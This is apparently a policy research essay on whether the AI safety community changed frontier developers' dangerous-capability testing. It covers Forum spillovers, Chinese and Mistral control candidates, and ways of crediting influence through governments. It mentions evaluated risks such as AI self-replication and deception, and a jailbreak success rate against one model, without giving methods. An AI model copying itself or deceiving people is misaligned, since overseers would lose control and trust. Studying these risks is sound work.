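| Strongly tied members (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) | 80.0% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weakly tied members (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft) | 68.9% | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
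| Non-members | 40.7% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft look much more like the strongly tied developers than like the other weakly tied ones. Contamination through the Forum would produce this pattern. Amazon, for instance, had reported tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by the end of 2024, a few months after it joined.

Selection would produce the same pattern. The Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale and already have safety reviews. Several non-members, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, are not known for building such models, so they had less to test. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the commitments made little sense for some signatories. All six members had also signed in July 2023, before the Forum existed or within days of its launch, which suggests that they were already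 more willing or under more pressure. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored only 37%, but this is weak evidence of the Forum's influence because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and a company in that position was unlikely to publish much about safety.

A small part of the gap comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon and Anthropic two points for belonging to the Forum: one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that circulates information on risks. All six members earned both points. Removing these two indicators for every company reduces the gap from about 34 points to about 30.

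The three strongly tied companies averaged 80% and the other thirteen averaged 47%, a gap of 33 points. The Forum may have narrowed that gap by raising the scores of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are among the thirteen. If the Forum is the only reason those three outscored the non-members, a researcher should drop them from the control group, which would widen the gap to 39 points. If they would have scored just as well without the Forum, the researcher should keep them, because they are much closer to Google and OpenAI in size and ability than Adobe is. A researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which is true.

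The ten non-members are not an untreated control group either, since every company in the study had signed the commitments. The AI safety community had probably helped to put the risk that a model might copy itself on the White House list, but it seems to have had less influence on whether companies tested for it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon had tested for self-copying.

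The last column of the table shows a channel that reached every company. The commitments asked companies to join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and all 16 earned the point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Because they all joined, comparing them can't reveal any effect the consortium had. That effect may have been small. Wang and colleagues doubted that the consortium circulated information about risks, and the point records only membership.

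All 16 companies also scored on the indicator for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, because companies naturally advertise their products' abilities. A government programme and ordinary advertising thus produced the same result in the data.

The Forum's work also reaches government. The Forum joined the consortium in February 2024 and has commented on several NIST drafts, and NIST's website hosts the Forum's material on reporting AI incidents. A practice that began at Anthropic could therefore reach a non-member through the Forum and then NIST, even if the non-member never dealt with Anthropic or the Forum.

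### What business customers ask for

A bank choosing an AI model has good reasons to ask whether it leaks personal data, invents figures or stops working at busy times. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, because almost all of that harm would fall on other people, while the bank would pay for the tests through higher prices. Without outside influence, business customers would probably demand mostly tests of privacy, reliability and ordinary security.

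The usual forms of assurance reflect this. SOC 2, an audit that American companies often request from software suppliers, covers security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, including risks to society, but lets the organisation choose the tests. A developer could satisfy both without testing how well its model answers questions about biological weapons.

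Cyberattacks are an exception, because attackers could use a model that can find software flaws against the bank itself. Customers might want developers to test for that ability even if there were no safety community.

The White House scores offer an indirect check on customer pressure. IBM, Salesforce, Palantir and Cohere all sell mainly to businesses or governments, so pressure from those customers should be most visible in their scores. None of the four had reported safety evaluations by the end of 2024, but IBM and Cohere had described their models' limitations and appropriate uses, which a buyer needs to know before installing one. Cohere's later safety framework also scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. This suggests that customers were not pushing hard for dangerous-capability tests, at least up to early 2025. The evidence is far from conclusive, because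 customers might see no need for such tests on models well behind the frontier.

Buyers who do care now have more information. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index intended partly to help decision-makers choose models. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for attempts to get 54 models to help with chemical or biological weapons. On the biological test, for example, a single attempt has a 6.2% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

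These scores describe a model's safeguards, not what it could do without them. The scores exist, but it is too early to know whether buyers will use them. If they did, they would put pressure on every ranked developer at once, including those with no ties to the safety community.

Supplier contracts and questionnaires are usually confidential, so the channel could be stronger than it looks. Several kinds of document would reveal it.

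| Who might ask | What they have their own reasons to ask about | What would show demand for dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Privacy, accuracy, reliability, security | A supplier questionnaire that requests results on biological or chemical weapons |
| Cloud platform | Legal compliance, malicious code, quality of service | Terms that require those results before the platform offers a developer's model |
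| Government buyer | Data protection, national security | A purchasing rule that makes the contract depend on them |
| Insurer | Claims from errors, data breaches and lawsuits | Cheaper or wider cover for developers that run the tests |
| Auditor | Whether a company follows its own procedures | An audit standard that names the tests |

Cloud platforms are probably the most promising place to look for Forum standards spreading to non-members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, and they sell access to other developers' models, including Mistral's, as well as their own. If Microsoft refused to offer a Mistral model until it had seen biological test results, a standard agreed among Forum members would have reached Mistral, which is not a member.

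Such a clause would establish exposure, but to show a response, a researcher would need a developer that started testing after the clause reached it, and preferably a statement as direct as Microsoft's about Seoul. The researcher would also need to know where the clause came from. If an insurer demanded cyber tests after paying for several AI-assisted attacks, it would be reacting to its own losses, and the resulting tests would belong to the untreated trend. But if it had taken its list of tests from METR's template, the tests would count as a spillover from the community.

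## Whether any developer remained unexposed

A clean control group needs at least one developer that the AI safety community's ideas never reached. The four best candidates are the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). All four received an F for risk assessment in the 2026 *AI Safety Index*. None belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or has a known testing agreement with the American government.

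A low grade does not show that a company was unexposed to the AI safety community, even though its inaction makes it look like a company from a world without that community. To judge exposure, we need to know what reached each company, regardless of what it did next.

### Grades and known contacts

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades describe the companies as they were then. Z.ai and Alibaba each received an overall D-, with scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale where a C is worth 2. DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, both failing grades. None of the four had published a safety framework. The only dangerous-capability result any of them had published for its flagship model was Z.ai's CyberGym score.

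The index's safety frameworks category mixes exposure with response. Z.ai and Alibaba had no frameworks but received a D- because reviewers gave some credit for signing voluntary commitments and for having safety teams. A researcher who used that grade to measure company practice would partly be measuring whether companies had signed commitments.

The table lists each company's known contacts with the community's ideas, along with any testing that outsiders know about.

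| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.ai | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ties to the community | None known | None known | Chief executive signed a Future of Life Institute statement | None known |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| EU code of practice | No public position | No public position | No public position | Signed |
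| Outside tests of its models | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Chinese state-affiliated institute | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Chinese state-affiliated institute | Chinese state-affiliated institute | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Its own dangerous-capability tests | Press reports of unpublished tests | None published | Safety evaluations, no details | None published |

The table omits two channels because they do not distinguish the companies. All four can read the Frontier Model Forum's public briefs, and there is no public evidence of what their customers ask them to test.

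Z.ai has more contact with the community than its grade suggests. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it. One signature matters much less than a safety-minded founder or years of funding, but it counts against treating Z.ai as an untreated control. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, unlike the other three candidates.

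Mistral's leaders know the community's arguments, because they argue against them. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and believes some large companies exaggerate these fears to win regulations that would lock out smaller competitors. He has also said there is little scientific evidence for existential risk, including for the claim that language models can help make biological weapons.

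### How the ideas reached China

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. Singer does not name the other companies, so DeepSeek and Alibaba may have declined or may never have been approached.

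Seven months later, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Each company promised to put someone in charge of AI safety, to have red-teaming experts test its models before release, and to tell the public about its models' abilities, limitations and risks. Singer judges that the Seoul commitments directly inspired these, because the two texts make similar promises and sometimes use identical language.

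The organisers' earlier approach and the overlap in signatories make Singer's explanation more likely. Z.ai had already signed at Seoul, and two other signatories of the Chinese text, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the Seoul list in February 2025. The wording alone would not settle the question, because red-teaming and transparency were common ideas in AI policy by late 2024, and American companies had promised both to the White House in 2023.

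Singer also writes that the Chinese government often launches a domestic version of an international initiative shortly before joining the international one, because ideas with Chinese roots have more legitimacy at home. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. If this is right, the domestic branding of the 2024 commitments is weak evidence of where they came from, since a borrowed idea could be branded as Chinese just as a home-grown one could. This also makes Singer's view harder to disprove.

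Meetings between scientists were another route of exposure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes a series led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists. In March 2024, participants in Beijing agreed on five red lines for AI: copying itself without permission, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving people. In September, a second statement called for frontier safety frameworks. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, so it has an interest in showing that such exchanges matter, but the dates at least show that thresholds were under discussion in Beijing two months before the Seoul summit.

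Testing methods followed in July 2025, when Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on further development or release. This structure is very close to the one ARC Evals proposed in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that the framework recommends checking the biological red lines with benchmarks that include the Center for AI Safety's WMDP questions.

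The laboratory then applied the framework to 18 models, including several from DeepSeek and Alibaba and one from Mistral. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results for seven areas of risk, among them cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line, but for biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. The paper's introduction cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on the risks of frontier AI.

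The laboratory also used Inspect, free testing software that the UK's AI Safety Institute developed. This is unusually solid evidence because the software's origin is certain. However, the laboratory lists Inspect among its tools for measuring general ability, where it is useful for tasks with many steps, and its main platform for that work was OpenCompass. Researchers can also download free software without sharing its developers' concerns. The choice of risks and the red and yellow lines are better evidence that the community's ideas reached Shanghai.

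*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls this work a significant step forward because Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But the laboratory did the work, and no developer had to adopt the framework. It shows that DeepSeek and Alibaba had access within China to the community's methods and to results for their own models, but not that either company used them.

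### Reasons for testing that began in China

The Chinese commitments leave out the most distinctive part of the Seoul commitments. They set no capability thresholds and no point at which a company must stop, and they do not require companies to publish a framework. The closest equivalent is a promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines". For large models, the China AI Industry Alliance prioritizes testing reasoning, decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance. It does not mention biological weapons. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show its support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

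The omission of thresholds matters because they were the community's main contribution to the Seoul text. If the Chinese drafters borrowed from Seoul but dropped the thresholds, DeepSeek and Alibaba were only weakly exposed to the community's influence. A July 2025 update to the Chinese text came somewhat closer to the community's concerns, with a request that companies assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields".

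It is unclear whether DeepSeek accepted the update. The Future of Life Institute lists the July 2025 version for all three Chinese companies, but Elmgren and colleagues report that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. A reader's comment under their article disputes this and claims that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were implementing the first set of commitments. If those disclosures exist, they would be better evidence of DeepSeek's response than whether it signed.

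China had also been building its own AI rules. The industry alliance had organised an earlier pledge whose recommendations, according to Singer, contributed to Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment. Concordia AI compares this to a licensing system, because regulators get access to a model before release and both provincial and national officials must approve it. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 systems.

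The assessments mainly check for banned political content, discrimination and commercial violations, not dangerous capabilities. As of mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute knew of no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks. But Chinese officials have their own reasons to address them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces the country's emergency planning to a system that dates from the early 2000s and has handled natural disasters and public health crises. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Even without the safety community's influence, a government that already prepares for epidemics could ask whether AI might cause one.

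Domestic and foreign influences are often hard to separate, even within one test. In November 2025, the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. Any cybersecurity agency might worry about that, but the report also refers to risk frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers.

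Alarm at what AI can do might prompt testing in any country. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute describes alarm among leaders in finance, technology and government around the world. If Alibaba began testing for cyber risk as a result, some of that testing would belong to the untreated trend, because Alibaba would have been reacting to a real danger. But it would have learned of the danger from tests published by Anthropic, which has strong ties to the AI safety community, and those tests might not have existed without the community.

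### Why a company might publish nothing

A developer may publish no framework and no test results for at least three reasons. It may be unexposed, exposed without changing its practices, or testing without publishing. The *AI Safety Index* could give it an F in all three cases, but only an unexposed developer would be a clean control.

Mistral may have been exposed to the AI safety community without being influenced by it. It signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, and its chief executive rejects the argument for one. Researchers cannot confirm that the community had no effect unless they know what Mistral would have done without that exposure. If Mistral instead reacted to the community by testing less, an F grade would not show it, because F is the lowest grade.

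A company that tests without publishing makes the measured outcome wrong. DeepSeek may be doing this. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a September 2025 South China Morning Post report in which unnamed sources said DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks. Attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed, and Chang and Hsiao could not give details of the evaluation's scope or timing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also treats the tests as reported rather than established, but says they covered self-replication and cyberattacks.

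Unnamed sources are weak evidence that the tests took place, and without a date nobody can tell whether they came before or after DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments. Still, the company's silence is not much evidence against the tests, because it would probably be quiet about them even if it had run them. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore non-profit on AI governance, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. Chinese companies tend not to, because a model with known risks may struggle to win over regulators and investors. The Future of Life Institute also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval.

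Z.ai's survey answers show that a company can do more than its publications suggest. Z.ai told the institute that it released the same version of GLM-5 that it used in its final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. It commissioned no outside tests before release. Its safety team has more than ten technical staff, working mainly on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Z.ai also reported holding an emergency drill and setting up 24-hour contacts with government agencies for specific risks. These answers don't establish that it tested for biological weapons or cyberattacks, but they include safety work that an F based on public documents doesn't reflect.

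The choice between these readings can reduce the estimate by more than half. Suppose a researcher treats all four companies as unexposed and assumes that the other five in the index would also have received an F for risk assessment without the community. The community's estimated effect is then 2.3 grade points at each strongly tied developer, 1.3 at Meta and 0.7 at xAI, which averages 1.0 across the nine companies. Now suppose that the four are unexposed but run unpublished tests that merit a D, or 1 point, and that the other five would also have earned a D without the community. The effect falls to 1.3 at each strongly tied developer, 0.3 at Meta and −0.3 at xAI, for an average of 0.4 across the nine.

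### How far each company qualifies

Mistral was exposed, because it signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and European regulators can now ask it for the kinds of tests that METR and Anthropic promoted. This weakens the comparison, because Mistral is probably the most similar of the four to an American developer in its customers and legal environment.

Z.ai does not qualify as unexposed either. It was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, and its chief executive has publicly supported a much stricter policy than most of the industry would accept. Researchers could use it to study why exposure sometimes produces so little published testing, but not to learn what happens without exposure.

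Alibaba and DeepSeek come closer to being unexposed. Neither signed at Seoul, and the Chinese commitments of December 2024 included little of the threshold idea. There is no firm evidence that either company was asked to adopt the community's practices before then, although Seoul's organisers may have approached them, and their engineers could read everything METR and Anthropic had published. After that date, both are better described as lightly exposed. The EU's AI Act may also apply to them if they offer a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

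DeepSeek's record before December 2024 is not very useful as a comparison. The company was still little known outside China, and its models had only begun to approach the best American ones. It published no dangerous-capability tests in 2023, but that could be because it had no model worth testing. Alibaba is much larger and has a longer record, so it is probably the better candidate for that period, but its lack of published tests has the same possible explanations.

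Even a Chinese developer with no exposure to the safety community would be a poor control for OpenAI or Anthropic. American developers face pressures of their own that are unrelated to that community. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves, and investors may welcome a detailed risk report. In China, a developer has more reason to satisfy regulators privately. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to compare the two countries fairly, and it gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them.

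Difference-in-differences would remove these differences if they had stayed constant, but they did not. China's registration rules took effect in August 2023, one month before Anthropic published the first company safety framework. Chinese developers' reasons for testing therefore changed at almost the same time as the community's main idea reached American companies. Chinese developers' safety staff now had to prepare for a government assessment of what their chatbots would say, and American developers had no such assessment to pass. There is little reason to think that, without the community, OpenAI's testing would have followed the same path as Alibaba's.

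## Whether influence through governments counts as community impact

Most of the influences that may have spoiled the control group came through governments. The Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the EU code reached companies with few direct links to the AI safety community. If the community helped shape those policies, do the changes that followed count as its impact?

Whether to count influence through governments depends on what someone wants to decide. A funder deciding whether to pay for another safety researcher at Meta needs to know only the effect of the community's direct ties to the company, not whether the community inspired SB 53, because that law will very probably apply to Meta with or without the grant.

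Judging the whole field requires measuring its effect on the entire industry, including any effect that reached developers through governments. This can differ greatly from the effect of adding one more researcher. If a law already made every company test thoroughly, another researcher might add almost nothing, even though the people who got the law passed had changed the entire industry.

Even people who are asking about the whole field disagree about what belongs in the total.

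### Counting every change that would not have happened otherwise

Under the simplest rule, any improvement that would not have happened without the community counts as its impact, however many officials and companies acted in between. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. The judge James Edelman discusses it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, using a case in which a truck driver's carelessness and another driver's speeding together led to the second driver's injury. The High Court held the truck driver liable. Justice McHugh explained that logic alone cannot show that the second person's fault stops the first person's from being a cause; that conclusion requires a legal rule. By the same reasoning, Michelle Donelan's decision to promote capability scaling doesn't stop ARC Evals from being a cause of British policy.

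One objection is that the test is too generous. ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's ambitions and Scott Wiener's persistence may all have been necessary too, in which case each would get credit for the whole result. The political scientist Steven Teles and the policy researcher Mark Schmitt write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2011) that many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind a new law, but that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. They compare two long, well-funded and carefully organised American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. In 2010 Congress passed health care reform, while the emissions limits never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

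A defender of the test can accept all this, because an outcome can have more than one cause. It could be true both that SB 53 would have failed without the community and that it would have failed without Wiener. But adding such claims together would count the same law more than once.

The test can also be too strict. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have done it without the other, so by this test neither made a difference. If GovAI would have proposed capability thresholds had ARC Evals not done so, ARC Evals likewise gets no credit. This is a serious problem when ranking organisations but a small one when judging the field, because both organisations belong to the community and neither would exist in a world without it.

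### Counting only direct influence

Others would not count influence through governments, because officials made their own decisions. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, though much the same people lobbied him both times. California voters hold Newsom responsible for those choices, and it seems odd to credit them to a non-profit that helped with an earlier bill.

Research on expert influence gives this view some support. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special journal issue describes "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise on a policy problem. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In the same issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the post-war economy and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from politics. Haas concludes that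 such networks can influence the form of particular policies, but that the distribution of international power strongly limits how far states follow the networks' preferences.

There is also a practical argument for leaving out governments, which is that it would at least keep inflated claims out of the total. Advocates have strong reasons to exaggerate their influence, and a researcher can check who founded a company more easily than who changed a minister's mind.

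The argument from officials' free choice would also rule out the community's influence on companies, because Anthropic's managers make their own decisions too. If a governor's choice removes the community's credit for a law, a manager's choice should remove its credit for a company's tests, and no impact would be left to count. It is better to separate responsibility from causation, so that Newsom can be responsible for SB 53 while the community is one of its causes.

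Haas's main argument also explains how experts can influence people who decide freely. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem turn to specialists, who explain what causes what, propose policies and help governments work out what their interests are. The officials still make the decision, but they choose from options the specialists helped to write. Britain's adoption of capability thresholds in 2023 fits this description well.

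The AI safety community only partly fits Haas's definition. Its members broadly share a worry about catastrophe, but they disagree about whether testing helps, and in 2023 many computer scientists did not accept their claim to expertise. Haas's theory covers more than scientists, but Cross (2013) points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most studies have looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Haas plausibly explains how influence could work but does not estimate how often it occurs.

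Asking the officials would not settle the matter either. Itad's *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (2021) warns that some decision-makers dislike crediting outsiders, so an official's failure to mention outside influence is weak evidence that there was none.

### Dividing the credit

A third approach divides the total change in practice among the contributors. Suppose the community's work alone would improve developers' practice by 10 units and government demand alone would improve it by 20, but together they improve it by 60, which is 30 more than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if a law made every company run tests and the community supplied tests worth running.

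The "but for" test compares the actual result with the result if one contributor had been absent.

Community's counterfactual credit = 60 − 20 = 40

Government's counterfactual credit = 60 − 10 = 50

These add up to 90, although practice improved by only 60. The extra 30 units needed both contributors, so the test counts them twice.

The Shapley value, a method from the mathematics of cooperation, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. If the community comes first, it adds 10. If it comes second, it raises the total from 20 to 60, adding 40. Its average is 25. The government adds 20 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, an average of 35. The two shares add up to 60 because each side gets what it would have achieved alone plus half of the extra 30 they achieve together.

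| Figure | Community | Government | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 10 | 20 | Predicting what one side would achieve if the other did nothing |
| Counterfactual credit | 40 | 50 | Judging what would have been lost without that contributor |
| Shapley value | 25 | 35 | Sharing out credit without counting anything twice |

If the government would have made the same demand without the community, the industry-wide effect is 40 and the government's 20 is the untreated trend. The Shapley value of 25 is a fair way to divide a result, which is useful when several organisations report to the same donor, but it does not correspond to any world that could have existed.

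The funder can't decide what to do next from these figures, because they cover all the community's work, and the next grant could achieve much more or much less per pound than the average.

Sempere nevertheless believes that donors should use Shapley values, and gives a good example. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. If both give to one project, they produce 15 units of benefit. If each funds a separate project, they produce 10 units apiece, or 20 in total. Each can claim counterfactual credit for all 15 units of the joint project, so two donors who maximise counterfactual credit will choose it and produce less. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for separate projects, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to fund separate projects.

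But the advice fails if Bob has already paid. Alice can now produce 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere, yet she would still go elsewhere if she followed the same Shapley values. A law that has already passed is like Bob's payment, so someone deciding what to do after SB 53 should take the law as given and ask what their own work would add.

Shapley values also depend on how one counts the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share for the same work falls to about 45,000. Likewise, splitting the government into a legislature and a regulator, neither of which achieves anything without the other, lowers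 the AI safety community's Shapley value from 25 to 20.

Credit is harder to assign if the community is the reason the government acted. Without the community, there would then have been no government demand and no improvement, so the community's counterfactual credit would be 60 instead of 40. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, studies cases like this, in which one cause can prompt another, and argues that each cause should get full credit for any effect it produces individually. Weitze considers any division of the jointly produced effects defensible, so each cause has a range of possible credits.

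| | Community | Government |
|---|---|---|
| The government would have acted anyway | 10 to 40 | 20 to 50 |
| The government acted only because of the community | 10 to 60 | 0 to 50 |

The government's minimum falls to zero in the second case because even the 20 units from its own demand depended on the community. The Shapley value does not resolve this, because it can be calculated in two ways. One version treats the government's action as fixed and again gives the community 25 and the government 35. The other assumes the government would not have acted without the community, which reverses the shares to 35 and 25. Both versions are mathematically sound, but they differ over whether the credit for a chain of events belongs to whoever started it or whoever finished it.

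Weitze advises working out the best decision directly where possible, and otherwise reporting the whole range. That seems right here. The range of 10 to 60 is wide even though the example assumes perfect knowledge of what would have happened in every case, which nobody has for AI policy.

### Counting harms on the same terms

If the community gets credit for good results that depended on other people's decisions, it should also take the blame for bad ones. Some members of the effective altruism movement think the worst such result is the AI race. On this view, early warnings about powerful AI excited the people who went on to build it, and members of the community helped bring DeepMind's founders together and helped start OpenAI.

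Policy can also cause harm, for instance if SB 53 leads companies to write vaguer promises. Teles and Schmitt observe that an early, little-noticed success can mobilise the opposition and make later change harder. If the federal challenge to state AI laws is partly a reaction to bills like Wiener's, an estimate of the community's impact that includes SB 53 should also include any resulting loss of protection.

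The "but for" test can make harm look like nobody's fault. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can correctly say that the damage would have happened anyway, which resembles the defence that someone else would have funded OpenAI. The Shapley value instead assigns each of the ten people a tenth of the blame.

One reasonable reply is that a faster AI race is not a change in how developers test their models. The industry-wide effect covers changes in practice, so it can include a company that tested less in reaction to the community, but other harms need their own measure. The community could have improved testing everywhere and still have made the world more dangerous. Another reasonable reply is that judging harms and benefits on equal terms means requiring equal evidence for both. Anyone who blames the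 community for the race has to show that DeepMind and OpenAI would not have found founders and money elsewhere, and that Google would not have built large models just as soon. That is at least as hard as showing that Britain would not have adopted capability thresholds without the community.

The first rule is the best one for judging the whole field, as long as it covers harms. It measures what someone judging the field wants to know. Its main defect is double counting, which matters only when several contributors add up their claims.

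### When an indirect effect counts

An improvement that came through a government belongs in the industry-wide effect if it meets three conditions:

- The government would not have adopted a similar policy, or would have adopted it later, without the community.
- The community's idea survived translation into policy, so that developers received a demand which still contained it.
- The policy changed what developers did.

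A claim can fail at any of these points. National-security agencies might have wanted tests for biological weapons anyway. The Chinese commitments of 2024 left out capability thresholds. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments but had still published no framework by the end of 2025. Microsoft's framework is a much stronger case because it contains thresholds and the company traces it to Seoul, though the first condition remains in doubt.

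Each further condition makes the whole claim less certain. Someone who is 70% confident of the first condition, 70% confident of the second given the first, and 70% confident of the third given both should be only about 34% confident that all three hold.

People within effective altruism disagree most about the first condition. Sceptics say that films such as *The Terminator* had long since made dangerous AI a familiar idea, and that rapid progress in language models would have alarmed governments anyway. They also point to Australia, where official statements about AI safety seem to focus more on deepfakes and jobs than on extinction. Defenders reply that the community helped to create and staff government institutes and outside testing organisations, often by taking jobs that paid less. The sceptics are probably right that governments would have taken an interest, but films like *The Terminator*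 don't explain where specific proposals such as capability thresholds came from.

Evaluators can check claims of this kind using contribution analysis. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) traces the method to the evaluator John Mayne, who introduced it in 1999. The evaluator writes down how each step should have led to the next, gathers evidence on each step, looks for rival explanations, and revises the account. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, describes its use on American advocacy campaigns. Recent guidance from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group recommends explaining how the change happened before examining the role of the programme under study. For British policy, that would mean first explaining why Sunak wanted a summit, then asking what ARC Evals contributed.

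But the method's definition of a cause is weaker than the first condition. According to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Making causal claims*, a programme is a "contributory cause" if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that together produced the result. A different package might have produced the same result. If British officials would otherwise have borrowed thresholds from nuclear safety, ARC Evals contributed to Britain's policy, but Britain would have had a policy anyway. An evaluator could fully document that contribution and still not know the industry-wide effect.

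As Ton, Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, most studies that use this method also do not estimate the size of a contribution, even though their funders often want an estimate. Teles and Schmitt are more pessimistic and regard the evaluation of advocacy as a matter of trained judgement, more like intelligence analysis than science. In a later interview, published in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles added that people nearly always read too much into political success, because a poor strategy can succeed by luck.

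### Bringing a policy forward and causing it

The first condition covers two claims. The community may have caused a policy that would otherwise never have existed, or it may have brought forward a policy that was coming anyway. Suppose a law improves practice by 20 units each year it is in force. If the community brought the law forward by two years, the community's effect is 20 units in each of those two years and zero after that, a total of 40. If the law would never have passed without the community, the total after ten years is 200.

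Whether the community caused the law or only hurried it along, the evidence looks the same during the first two years. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so even a perfect measurement of its effects in 2026 could not show which happened. The answer depends on what California would have done later without the community's influence, perhaps after a serious AI accident.

Adopting a policy sooner can still matter a great deal. AI developers release much more capable models every year, so starting tests two years earlier could cover the period in which a dangerous ability first appears. An early policy can also shape later ones. The Seoul text included the threshold idea before European officials finished their code, and a 2027 version would have come after other rules were already in place.

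But moving early can also do harm. Teles and Schmitt note that passing a modest law often leads politicians to believe they have dealt with a problem, and uses up campaigners' energy. If SB 53 does this, California could end up with a weaker law in 2030 than it would have had without the community. Early policies also may not last. Teles and Schmitt contrast airline deregulation, which survived strong initial opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which later Congresses gradually undid. An estimate of the community's effect on policy therefore needs to specify a date, because the effect in 2026 could be very different from the effect in 2036.

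### Claiming a policy and keeping the control group

Anyone who credits the community with SB 53 is saying that the community changed what xAI does, so they cannot also use xAI to show how a developer behaves without the community. This inconsistency is easy to miss when the two claims appear in different places, such as a non-profit's annual report that lists the law as an achievement and a statistical study that classes companies subject to the law as untreated.

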